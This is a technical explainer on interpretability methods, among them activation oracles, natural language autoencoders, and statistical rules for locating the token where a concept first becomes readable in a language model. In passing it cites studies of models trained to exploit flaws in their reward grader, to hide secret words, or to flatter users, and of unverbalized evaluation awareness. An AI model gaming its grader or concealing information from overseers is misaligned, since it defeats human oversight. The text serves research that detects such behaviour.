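Two methods from early 2024 used ordinary models with no extra training. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, took a hidden state from a source run and patched it into a target run with a different prompt. A patchscope is one choice of settings for the two runs. For the spider prompt, it could look like this:

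| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Source prompt | "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" |
| Source position t and layer l | "webs", layer 20 |
| Source model | Gemma-3-4b-pt |
| Target prompt | "Tell me facts about X" |
| Target position t* and layer l* | "X", layer 3 |
| Target model | The same model |
| Mapping f | None; the state goes in unchanged |

With h* for the states of the target run, patching means

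h*(t*, l*) ← f(h(t, l))

The target model then runs its remaining layers and writes a continuation. If it lists facts about spiders, the state at "webs" contained enough information to identify a spider. The mapping f is used when the two models store information differently, as when a larger model describes the states of a smaller one.

Only the hidden state passes from the source prompt to the target run, but the target model's own layers can add information. With the target prompt "The capital of X is", a state that contains only "France" could still produce "Paris". Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the information can be decoded with the help of the later computation.

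The logit lens is a patchscope too. It patches the state, unchanged, into the last layer of the same model, while the tuned lens first applies a trained map to the state. Patching into an earlier layer gives the model more steps to interpret the state, and this seems to help. Using a target prompt that just repeats tokens, Ghandeharioun and colleagues predicted the source model's next word from layer 10 upwards better than they could with the logit lens or a regression version of the tuned lens, on all four models they tested.

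Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, asked the model to summarise a message and put the hidden state where the message should be. They filled five placeholder tokens with the same state at layer 3 of LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. Models tend to keep writing after they have used up what the state contains, so the researchers scored each word i of the summary:

relevancy(i) = P(word i | earlier words, state) − P(word i | earlier words)

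In the summary "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", "Everest" should score high because it is unlikely without the state, while "attraction" should score low because it is predictable from "popular tourist". But the score can't distinguish what the state contained from what the later layers derived from it. If the state contained only "spider" and the later layers turned that into "eight", "eight" would also score high.

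In a test on text games, Chen and colleagues gave the model only the hidden state at an object's last mention and had it choose between the object's true condition and a false one. The model was right 60 to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did better with states from later layers. It was about as accurate as a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

### Activation oracles

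Ordinary models never receive a mid-layer state as input during training, so the quality of their descriptions depends on how well they happen to handle such input. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt proposed LatentQA, which trains a model to answer questions about hidden states. According to Barez and colleagues, each training example consists of a hidden state, a question and an answer. The state might come from a conversation in which the model was told to talk like a pirate, and the question would ask about its persona. In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained readers on more varied data and called them activation oracles.

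An oracle starts as a copy of the target model, meaning the model under study. Its prompt gives a layer number, one placeholder for each hidden state and a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where the first two question marks are the placeholders. After an early layer of the oracle, the program adds the target's hidden state v to the oracle's own state h at the placeholder:

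h' = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and v/‖v‖ is v rescaled to length one, so the added vector is always as long as h. If h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (0, 200), then h' = (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9), and v = (0, 2) would give the same result. The oracle therefore receives the direction of a hidden state but not its length, so it can take states from different layers without separate calibration. When Karvonen and colleagues replaced h at this layer instead of adding to it, vector lengths grew 100,000-fold during training.

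They trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

| Task | Examples | Hidden states given | What the oracle must produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context prediction | 600,000 | One state in half the examples, a run of neighbouring states in the rest | The tokens just before or just after |
| Classification | 336,000 | One state in two-thirds of the examples, taken one to five tokens before the end of the text | Yes or no, for example on whether a review is positive |
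| Questions about a system prompt | 64,000 | A whole section of the conversation, or one to three states near its end | A sentence, for example on the assistant's tone |

In the context-prediction task, the runs of states and the text to predict are up to 20 tokens long according to the paper's main text and up to 50 according to its appendix. The task needs no labels, so researchers can extend it to any amount of text.

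None of the three tasks teaches the oracle to answer that something isn't known yet. In the classification examples, the state is usually taken after the text has settled the question, and in context prediction the oracle has to guess even when the next words are uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer when confidence is low. This is a problem for a researcher trying to find where a concept first appears. If the researcher asks which animal the text is about and supplies the state at "animal", the oracle will probably name one, although nothing up to that point identifies it.

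Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on states from 25, 50 and 75% of the target's depth and tested it mostly at 50%. Classification also worked well at 33 and 66%, depths not used in training, but much worse at 0 and 10%. Training took about 10 GPU hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The same oracle can read fine-tuned copies of its target. In a test called Taboo, researchers fine-tune a model to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle found the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

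### Asking the same question at every position

To find where "spider" becomes readable, a researcher can run the target model once on the whole prompt and save the state at each of the eleven positions, for example after layer 17 of 34. The researcher then gives the oracle eleven separate prompts, each with one state and the same question, such as "Layer 17: ? Which animal is this text about?" The prompts have to be separate because an oracle that receives several states at once can combine them.

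Full-sentence answers are awkward to compare across positions, so the researcher can ask a yes-or-no question, subtract the oracle's logit for "No" from its logit for "Yes", and plot the difference along the text. In its summary of the oracle research, Anthropic describes oracles used this way as probes "on demand", since the researcher only has to write a question instead of collecting labelled examples.

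The difference in logits is also more reliable than the answer itself. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen models often answer "No" to everything. On a test of whether the target was flattering the user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance, but its logits separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.83. The order of options can matter too. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* had an oracle choose between "evaluation" and "deployment", asked in both orders, and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the later word.

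Karvonen and colleagues informally tried a token-by-token reading. Qwen3-8B gave fourteen details about the film *Her*, three of them wrong. They gave the oracle the states at individual tokens of this answer and asked whether the model was confident that the statement was accurate. The oracle flagged three statements, two of which were wrong. Asking Qwen3-8B itself follow-up questions worked about equally well.

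*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) examines replies to a trick question about whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash their car. Qwen3-8B usually recommends walking, which would leave the car at home. For sixteen such replies, Jo gave the oracle a short span of states at each of six places, from the start of the reply to the recommendation, and asked whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". From the first place to the last, the oracle answered "walk" for 6, 8, 9, 12, 10 and 11 of the replies. The rise from the first place to the one just before the recommendation was not statistically significant, so the intention could have formed gradually or been there all along.

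### Natural language autoencoders

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know, which are mostly about facts in the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to train without such answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The describer receives a hidden state and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the original vector from this text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried much of its information.

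With D for the describer and R for the reconstructor, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is a description sampled from D(h)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The variance explained is 0 if the guess is always h̄, the average hidden state, and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. For example, if the average squared distance is 0.5 between the true states and h̄, and 0.15 between the true states and their reconstructions, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

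The describer starts as a copy of the target model, and a rescaled hidden state takes the place of one token in its prompt. The reconstructor is a copy of the target's layers up to the one the NLA reads, plus a linear map with a constant term that turns its last state into the reconstruction. Untrained copies produce nonsense, so training begins with a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a text up to some token and lists what a language model would probably be using there to predict the next words. The describer learns to produce this summary from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learns to produce the hidden state from the summary. The warm start alone explains around 30 to 40% of the variance.

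In the main training, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer is harder to train because its output consists of separate words, so the reconstruction error can't be differentiated through them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning. The describer writes several descriptions of the same state, the reconstructor turns each into a vector, and training makes the descriptions with the smallest errors more likely. A penalty keeps the describer from drifting too far from normal language. After this training, the variance explained was 0.6 to 0.8. In early runs without a warm start, some describers began to produce garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

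A high score doesn't mean a description is a good account of what the hidden state contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction kept improving. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar result by Chalnev, who independently developed much the same method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes classified the same states better.

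NLAs can still recover information that the target model is poor at reporting. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B about a writer's age or native language, or a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, the model answered better from NLA descriptions of its own states than from the text itself.

Each standard NLA reads only one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model, so it misses any concept that the model represents only in other layers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw this in a Claude model trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its replies. The output of an NLA just before the midpoint mentioned those flaws, but the output of NLAs two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits that resulted from them.

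Bazzani and Mossing gave the describer states from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B at once but still had the reconstructor rebuild only layer 24. This helped with concepts that are easier to read in early layers and did about as well or better on their other tests. Some oracles also read every layer. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) patches each layer of the target into the matching layer of the oracle. These readers miss less, but their answers don't show which layer the information came from.

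NLAs take a lot of compute to run. The versions for Claude write about 500 tokens per hidden state, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. For short prompts, Neuronpedia has free NLAs for layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders*). Each request can cover up to 16 tokens, enough for the whole spider prompt.

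### Asking a question or reading a description

The question put to an oracle limits the answers it can give and may suggest one of them. Jo tried three questions on the same hidden states from 16 replies, taken at the point where each reply had already recommended walking. When the question was "What answer is this model going to give?", the oracle got 2 of the 16 right. "What is the model recommending?" raised this to 7, and naming both options, "walk or drive", raised it to 11. Without the last question, Jo might have concluded that the states didn't contain the recommendation.

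When the question names the options, the oracle will also choose one even if the states contain nothing relevant. Jo supplied states from unrelated texts, such as recipes and computer code, and the oracle answered "drive" in 19 of 23 clear cases. For this oracle and question, "drive" is therefore weak evidence and "walk" is stronger evidence. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that oracles often give answers too vague to be wrong and make up details when pushed to be specific.

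A question can also lead the oracle to a conclusion that the target model never reached. Anthropic gives the example of a model that has noticed several clues about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to predict where users come from might infer this from those clues.

An NLA gets no question, so its descriptions can include something the researcher hadn't thought of. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that this is stronger evidence than the same answer from an oracle, because an oracle asked about Russian could have guessed yes. They are right that no question could have prompted the mention of Russian, but the NLA is also a capable language model, so it may have added the idea itself.

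The disadvantage is that the description may leave out what the researcher wants to know. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran NLAs at every token of four collections of transcripts, producing 4.7 million descriptions averaging about 130 tokens each. Another model judged whether each description was about the threat in the transcript, such as a hidden instruction or a lie. On three of the collections, it judged that only 1.3 to 30% were. For models trained to hide the words "moon", "ship" or "snow", the descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions.

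However, tokens inside an injected instruction were 13 to 66 times more likely than other tokens in the transcript to get a description about the injection. A simple model could use the layout of the conversation alone to select 5% of positions to read. On three of the collections, reading only those positions produced at least one relevant description 95.8% as often as reading every position. This saves money when a researcher only needs to know whether a concept appears. To find its first position, they still have to read the tokens before each hit.

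More training can make omissions worse. Bazzani and Mossing tested their NLAs repeatedly during training, and the results on every test improved greatly over the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became less likely to reveal the method behind a mathematical answer or the period of a book, although reconstruction continued to improve. They explain that a description has limited space, and such facts may help the reconstructor less than other details of the text.

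It makes sense to use an NLA first, to suggest what might be in the states, and then ask an oracle about it at each position. The describer can also be trained to serve as the oracle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several describers to answer questions, and these did better than an oracle that hadn't first been trained to describe states. Training a model beforehand to predict the preceding text often worked about as well, though, and took less compute. On some tests, rewording the question still changed the scores by about 10%.

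### One position or a window

A single state may not contain enough information to answer a complicated question. Bauer and colleagues took points where Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, or abandon its current line of reasoning, and asked the original oracle why. Its answers scored an average of 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it was given only the last token's state, and 2.10 when it was given the states of the last 50 tokens. The researchers also asked Qwen3-8B the same question, giving it the full text. The oracle matched Qwen3-8B's score with about 20 tokens and beat it with 50, though it still scored less than half the maximum. Hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of positions supplied, and the researchers now test oracles with at least 20 positions by default.

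With a window, the answer no longer shows which token carried the information. Suppose an oracle receives the states at "that", "spins" and "webs" and answers "spider". The state at "webs" might already have contained the spider, or the states might have contained only their own words and the oracle inferred the rest. Moving the window along the text doesn't settle this, because each step adds one state and drops another, and either change could alter the answer. A window that starts at the first token and grows only adds states, but it shows how much of the text the oracle needed, which may differ from the point where the target model identified the spider.

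Reading more positions doesn't always help. Karvonen and colleagues found that the whole prompt worked better than a single well-chosen token on every test except Taboo. On Taboo, one of their oracles, trained only on questions about system prompts, identified 4.4% of the secret words from the whole prompt and 21.6% from the token that opens the assistant's reply. The word is probably easiest to read at that token, and the other states interfere.

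Bazzani and Mossing found the same pattern when they averaged the states of neighbouring tokens before passing them to an NLA:

average state = (1/w) · Σ h(j, l)/‖h(j, l)‖, summed over the w tokens in the window

As the window's width w grows, a concept that only one token contains makes up a smaller share of the average. If every token in the window contains the concept, its share stays the same while unrelated details average out. On Taboo, the NLA found fewer secret words each time the window widened. In another test, Qwen3-8B had invented a fact because a tool was broken. Wider windows made the description more likely to mention the invention, until the window extended beyond the invented passage.

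The best window depends on how far the information extends, which a researcher looking for its first appearance doesn't yet know. The researcher can reasonably start with a wide window to check whether the information is there, then read the positions inside it one at a time. If none of the single readings succeeds, the information may be spread over several states, or the reader may be too weak to find it in one.

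### Better training and consensus sampling

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues published an improved recipe for training oracles, along with AObench, a set of eleven tests. These include finding a secret word, predicting the numbers in a calculation and giving different answers for identical tokens that follow different texts. The overall score corrects for guessing, so random answers get zero. On Qwen3-8B, the original recipe scored 0.244 and the new one 0.435.

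The largest gain came from new questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the target model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its hidden states. This was meant to stop the oracle from learning text inversion, where it recovers the nearby text and answers from that. Using these questions in place of the LatentQA data raised the score from 0.244 to 0.310. The other changes added less. They were reading five neighbouring layers at about 60 to 70% of the depth, practising context prediction on the target's own reasoning instead of web pages, and doubling the strength of the injected state:

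h' = h + 2 · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The new questions at first made the oracle hallucinate more, probably because it made more specific claims. With the other changes, its score for avoiding hallucinations then rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues still call the gain in capability marginal and consider the oracle's more specific answers the main benefit. They also trained oracles on narrow tasks, and these matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. So when a researcher knows exactly which concept to look for and has labelled examples, a probe is likely to work as well and use much less compute.

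Consensus sampling needs no further training. The researcher asks the same question about the same state ten times, with some randomness in the oracle's choice of words, and keeps the answer only if at least eight of the ten agree. On Taboo, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. With this rule, Bauer and colleagues kept an answer for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Per 1,000 items, the rule cuts wrong answers from about 534 to 11, but also cuts correct answers from about 466 to 183.

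The rule is useful at each position of a text, but it biases the search towards late appearances. If the oracle answers "spider" five times out of ten at "spins" and nine times at "webs", only "webs" counts. Agreement between samples also doesn't show that the answer came from the hidden state, because an oracle that tends to answer "drive" whatever the state contains could do so ten times out of ten. The researcher therefore also has to run the same ten samples on unrelated texts and discount any answer that passes the rule there.

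## Deciding at which token a concept first appears

In the last example, requiring eight of ten oracle answers to agree moved the first appearance of "spider" from "spins" to "webs". Every reader has a similar setting. The onset of a concept is the first position at which a particular reader detects it, given a stated layer and criterion.

### The order of work

Measuring an onset takes six steps:

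1. Write a prompt that identifies the concept through cues and either never names it or names it only later.
2. Mark the position of each cue and, if the name occurs, of the name.
3. List the words that will count as the concept.
4. Choose the layers to search and the criterion for a hit.
5. Run the reader at every position in those layers, on the prompt and on its controls.
6. Find the first position that meets the criterion.

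The first four steps have to come before anyone looks at a readout, because with the full grid visible it is easy to choose a layer where "spider" happens to appear early. The marks from step 2 limit what the result can mean. An onset before the first cue is a guess or an accident, since the causal mask prevents the model from using later tokens. If the onset is at or after the name, it may only reflect the word in the text.

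In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to accept any statement placed in a special tag in its prompt. They then used a word list to check whether the model still registered false statements as false. In the J-lens, they measured the strength of "false", "wrong", "incorrect", "mistaken" and their variants, including the Chinese terms that Qwen models tend to use. The original model's readings were much higher for a false statement than with no statement. The trained model's readings were about the same for false and true statements. Where the original model would have rejected the statement, the researchers had it read the trained model's reply, so that a difference in wording couldn't explain the result.

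One defensible way to fix the layers is to use the same relative depth everywhere, as in *U-Space*. Another is to use a range from earlier work, instead of choosing the layers that best fit the new labels. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does this by averaging over layers 24 to 58, which it takes from a study of Claude. The criterion for "appears in the lens" needs the same care, because it can vary even within one paper. Different experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* count a word as present if it ranks first, in the top three or in the top ten.

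### Onset by rank, by score and by persistence

Let r(t) be the best rank of any accepted word at position t, s(t) the concept's score there, and c(t) its score at the same position in a control prompt. Three common definitions of the onset are:

by rank: the smallest t with r(t) ≤ k

by score: the smallest t with s(t) − c(t) ≥ θ

by persistence: the smallest t with r ≤ k at t and at the next m − 1 positions

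An example shows how they differ. The prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs at night is", and the control replaces "spins webs" with "digs holes". The numbers below are invented and represent a single layer, with k = 10, θ = 3 and m = 3.

| Token (control) | Rank of "spider" | Score | Score in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 9 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| that | 70 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
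| spins (digs) | 14 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| webs (holes) | 4 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| at | 7 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| night | 3 | 8.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| is | 2 | 9.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

The onset is at "animal" by rank, at "spins" by score, and at "webs" by persistence. The hit at "animal" is only a guess because it comes before the cue. The score has clearly risen at "spins", but thirteen other words still rank higher.

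In this example the score criterion gives the most useful answer, but it depends on a good control. For some of its readouts, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* uses control words as the baseline instead of another prompt. It takes the log-probability that the J-lens gives to a set of words about evaluation and subtracts that of the control words. The paper also defines the moment of recognition as the first step at which a yes-or-no function equals one. That works as a definition, but in practice a method for reading hidden states gives a noisy score, so choosing the earliest step that counts as a hit can select a false positive as readily as a true one.

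A persistence rule filters out isolated errors. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) applied one across layers in an experiment that patches hidden states between prompts. It defined the onset as the first tested layer where the success rate exceeded 0.4 and stayed above it at the next tested layer. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 moved one onset in Llama-3-8B from layer 4 to layer 14. The study compares the onsets of the relation and the entity in a factual question, and their order stayed the same at all four thresholds in all four models. This suggests that the order of onsets can be more reliable than any single onset, although the four thresholds aren't independent tests because they were applied to the same curves.

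How long a concept must persist to count is partly arbitrary. *General Markers of Conscious Visual Perception and Their Timing*, a study of brain recordings, counted only effects that lasted more than 15 milliseconds, but acknowledged that no precise minimum exists. In a language model, a concept may be readable at a single comma or line break but not at the tokens around it. A rule requiring three consecutive tokens would miss that concept, along with any that first appears at either of the last two tokens of the prompt. Requiring the concept to be readable in several neighbouring layers at one token avoids both problems.

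### How many hits to expect by chance

Suppose the prompt has 40 tokens and the researcher reads 25 layers, which gives 1,000 cells. The vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and a hit is any accepted word in the top ten. If the rankings were completely random, a given word would be in the top ten of a given cell with probability 10/100,000, or 0.0001. The expected number of chance hits in the grid would be

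1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1 for one accepted word

1,000 × 20 × 0.0001 = 2 for twenty accepted words

The probability of at least one false hit is about 10% with one word and about 86% with twenty. Looking for the earliest hit makes this worse, because any false hit before the true one replaces it. If the concept really appears at token 30, a list of twenty words has about a 77% chance of producing a false onset in the 29 tokens before it. Reading one layer instead of 25 cuts the expected number of false hits from 2 to 0.08.

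Real rankings are not random, so this calculation is only a rough guide and usually gives too few false hits. Common tokens rank high everywhere, as the GPT-2 results showed, and animal names rank high in texts about animals. If "spider" reaches the top ten in 1% of cells in such texts, a grid of 1,000 cells contains ten false hits on average instead of the calculated 0.1.

Neighbouring cells also share information, so a false hit in one makes another nearby more likely. This doesn't change the average number of hits, but it groups them together, which makes the persistence rule less reliable. If cells were independent, one word would be in the top ten at three given tokens in a row with probability 0.0001³, or one in a trillion. If a hit at one token instead makes a hit at the next 50% likely, the probability is 0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.5, which is 25 million times higher.

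*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* uses a random baseline. When the right concept was among the candidates, the method ranked it in the top ten for 80 to 99% of prompts, while shuffled rankings would have done so for at most 0.33%. Chance can't explain that gap, but the baseline doesn't measure how often "black hole" would rank high in other text about astronomy. The study's other check is more informative on this question. Replacing only the hidden state with one from a paired prompt, while keeping the candidates fixed, shifted the ranking towards the other prompt's concept.

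### Setting the threshold from control prompts

Control prompts show how often false hits occur. They should match the test prompts in length, topic and layout but lack the cue. The researcher searches each control for the same words, at the same layers and positions, as in the test prompt, and records the best rank found anywhere in the grid. If the six lowest of these best ranks from 100 controls are 2, 3, 3, 6, 8 and 11, a top-eight criterion produces a false onset in 5% of the controls, and a top-eleven criterion in 6%.

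Brain researchers call this the maximum-statistic method. It doesn't assume that ranks are uniform or independent, because the controls have the same common words and the same related cells as the test prompts. Gurnee and colleagues used a simple version in their experiments on instructing a model to hold an idea in mind. They counted a trial as positive if the target word ranked first at any layer and position, and applied the same rule to trials without the instruction. The rate of positives in those trials was close to zero, so searching the whole grid had not created the effect.

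The number of controls limits how strong the evidence can be. If b of n controls do at least as well as the test prompt, the p-value is (b + 1)/(n + 1). With 20 controls, it can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048, even if none of them produces a hit.

### Prompts that differ in one cue

The best control for a particular onset is a second prompt that differs only in the cue. Because of the causal mask, the readouts cannot differ before the cue. If they do, there is a mistake in the code or the token alignment.

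Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, used this design with Greek sentences. Greek allows two word orders inside a relative clause without changing its meaning, so the researchers could build pairs of sentences that used the same words and differed only in that order. Before the clause began, a probe could tell the orders apart no better than chance in any layer. After it began, the probe did better than chance from early layers onwards. The causal mask guaranteed the chance result, but that result is still useful because it rules out a leak of the labels into the training data.

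Pairs can also show that a readout depends on context and not on the words at the position. In an example from *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, the concept "humour or irony" ranked 3rd at a phrase used sarcastically and 4,930th at the same phrase used sincerely. This is only one example, but the gap is so large that almost any threshold would separate the two uses.

A prompt with two cues needs more than one control. To find out whether either word alone is enough to identify the spider, the researcher can keep "spins" and change "webs", then do the reverse. The researcher can also move the whole cue. If "spins webs" comes six tokens later and the onset also moves by six tokens, the reader is probably responding to the cue rather than the position in the text.

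Probe scores can drift with token position alone. *ROM* (2026) tested for this in a probe that separates useful reasoning from overthinking. A classifier given only token positions and response length was right 50.3% of the time, which is chance. The probe scored 85.9% on the original hidden states, 86.4% after the researchers removed whatever position could predict, and 86.1% when they compared only tokens from similar positions. Drift therefore probably doesn't explain the probe's success.

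### Control concepts

A control concept is a word that has no reason to appear but that the researcher searches for in the same way, on the same prompt. Two kinds are useful for the spider prompt. Random words with about the same frequency and number of tokens as "spider", such as "kettle", show how often an arbitrary word would count as a hit. Names of other animals, such as "lobster", are a harder test. If "lobster" appears at "webs" as often as "spider" does, the result shows only that the text is about some animal.

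Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, show why the harder comparison is necessary. They asked models to list as many animals as possible and used the J-lens to track labels for groups of animals, such as "water". Before a model switched to a new group, that group's label became stronger. The labels of unrelated groups also rose, though less, and then dropped sharply at the switch. If the researchers had tracked only the new group's label, its whole rise would have looked like anticipation of that group. Subtracting the rise in the unrelated labels leaves a smaller effect specific to the group the model chose.

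### Repeating a sentence reader

A lens gives the same ranking every time it reads the same hidden state. An oracle or NLA can give a different answer each time because it samples its words. At each position, the researcher therefore estimates a proportion, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

for a true rate p and n samples. At p = 0.5 and n = 10, this is about 0.16. If the oracle answers "spider" five times out of ten at "spins" and seven times at "webs", the difference is well within sampling error, and it would be wrong to place the onset at "webs" because only that token passed a threshold of 0.6.

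A small number of samples also makes thresholds look more robust than they are. *Self-Commitment Latency* (2026) applies an onset rule to text instead of hidden states. A model answers five times after each successive part of its own reasoning, and the onset is the first point where the share of answers matching its final one reaches a threshold. The study uses these onsets to tell honest solutions from ones that rely on a hint. Varying the threshold from 0.5 to 1 changed the AUC only from 0.876 to 0.878. But with five answers, the share can only be a multiple of 0.2, so the six thresholds amount to three rules, requiring three, four or five matching answers. *Self-Commitment Latency* describes this stability as expected because of the coarse steps.

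As with consensus sampling, the researcher also has to repeat the same sampling on unrelated texts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies models that conceal a secret word, uses prompts such as arithmetic questions for this. To test a rule for finding onsets, the researcher can ask the same question at every position of such prompts and count how often the full rule, including the agreement between samples, produces an onset. That study used three random seeds per prompt, which helps measure how much the replies vary by chance, but three runs of one prompt are less informative than three different prompts.

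### When words split into several tokens

If a tokeniser splits a cue into several tokens, the onset may come later simply because the word takes up more positions. A model that receives "Colosseum" as one token instead of four could identify the building three positions earlier, but still at the same word. It's best to report the onset relative to the last token of the cue.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues handled words split into several tokens by averaging the tokens' states. This is convenient for comparing whole words, but it can weaken a signal that only the last token's state contains. In a four-token word, that state would make up a quarter of the average. The last token's state is the better choice for finding where a concept first appears.

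The concept's own name may also span several tokens. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the J-lens gave "black" at rank 8 for a text that described a black hole. Counting "black" as a hit would also count texts about black coffee, but a search for a single token that means the whole phrase would never find one.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* introduces the Concept Lens to solve this. It first has the model suggest complete phrases based on the prompt and fragments such as "black". It then places each phrase in a fixed carrier text, records the hidden states a little later in that text, and turns them into a direction for the whole phrase. The phrase's score is how closely this direction agrees with the hidden state under study. Across five models, the J-lens version put the right phrase in the top ten for 23 to 47% of prompts. This rose to 80 to 99% when the researchers added the right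 phrase to the candidates, so most failures occurred because the model never suggested it.

Someone measuring when a concept first appears usually knows which concept to look for, so they can score the same list of phrases at every token. If the list changed from token to token, the concept might seem to appear only when the model first suggested the phrase, even if an earlier hidden state already matched it.

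### Order over layers and order over tokens

Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which has the intermediate results 21 and 42, and the model correctly answered 49. At the final token, none of the three numbers was readable in the first third of the layers. All three then rose in the J-lens ranking together and began to separate at about 71% of the depth. The number 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers. Patching experiments showed the same order in the layers where the numbers affect the answer.

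This is an order over layers at one token. It shows that the model goes through the steps in sequence while processing "=", but not at which token each number first became available. Under the causal mask, the model could compute 21 at "17", 42 at "2" and 49 at "7", all before the final token. To find the order over tokens, a researcher would fix the layers and compare r(t) for each number along the prompt. The number 21 might be readable at the closing bracket and 42 only at "=", or the model might work out everything at "=".

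The criterion also affects the order in this example. The three numbers rise in the ranking together, so a loose criterion such as the top thousand could place their onsets in almost the same layer, while requiring first place separates them. Gurnee and colleagues report 25 evenly spaced layers on a scale from 0 to 100, so neighbouring readings are about four points apart, and the eight-point gap between the onsets of 21 and 42 is only about two readings.

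### Estimating an onset from many prompts

Neuroscientists have long had to decide when a response begins in a noisy recording, and some language-model researchers now borrow their methods. For *In Machina N400*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) ran 1,520 sentences through the model Phi-2. Half of the sentences ended in a word that made them impossible, as in a baker who "bakes sunlight". A classifier detected the anomaly above chance in layers 18 to 30 of 32, with a peak AUC of 0.723. It received only one number per layer, the average of all hidden-state entries across all tokens. Layer 18 is therefore the first layer where this average was enough to detect the anomaly, and a better method might have detected it in an earlier layer. Because the average covers all tokens, the study can't show where in the sentence the anomaly first appears.

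Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou used a cluster-based permutation test to decide which layers showed an effect. The test groups neighbouring points that pass a loose threshold into a cluster, adds up their test statistics and compares the total with totals from shuffled data. Rousselet (2024) points out in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets* that the resulting p-value applies only to the cluster as a whole. The test therefore supports the claim that an effect exists somewhere in the cluster, but not that it begins at layer 18.

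Rousselet simulated 10,000 recordings with a signal that began at 160 milliseconds and grew gradually, then compared six ways of estimating its onset. Four of them are shown here:

| Method | How it finds the onset | Median delay | Onsets too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change point | Looks for a change in the mean and variance of the test statistics | 24 ms | 5.6% |
| Cluster sum | Takes the first point of a significant cluster | 34 ms | 0.3% |
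| Maximum statistic | Takes the first point above the largest values in shuffled data | 44 ms | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate (Benjamini–Hochberg) | Limits the share of false positives among all positives | 22 ms | 32.3% |

The maximum-statistic method protects well against false detections, but its strict threshold makes the estimated onset late. It seems sensible to use it to decide whether a concept appears, then use a change-point method to estimate where. Rousselet's change-point method assumes that there is an effect to find, so it can't replace the maximum-statistic test. The delays in milliseconds don't translate into tokens. A signal that jumps at one word should be easier to locate than one that grows gradually.

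Rousselet also describes a mistake that is easy to make with token grids, which is to conclude that two tokens differ significantly because a concept is significant at one and not at the other. If "spider" is significant at "webs" and not at "spins", the researcher still has to test the difference directly, for example by subtracting the score at "spins" from the score at "webs" in each prompt and comparing the result with the controls.

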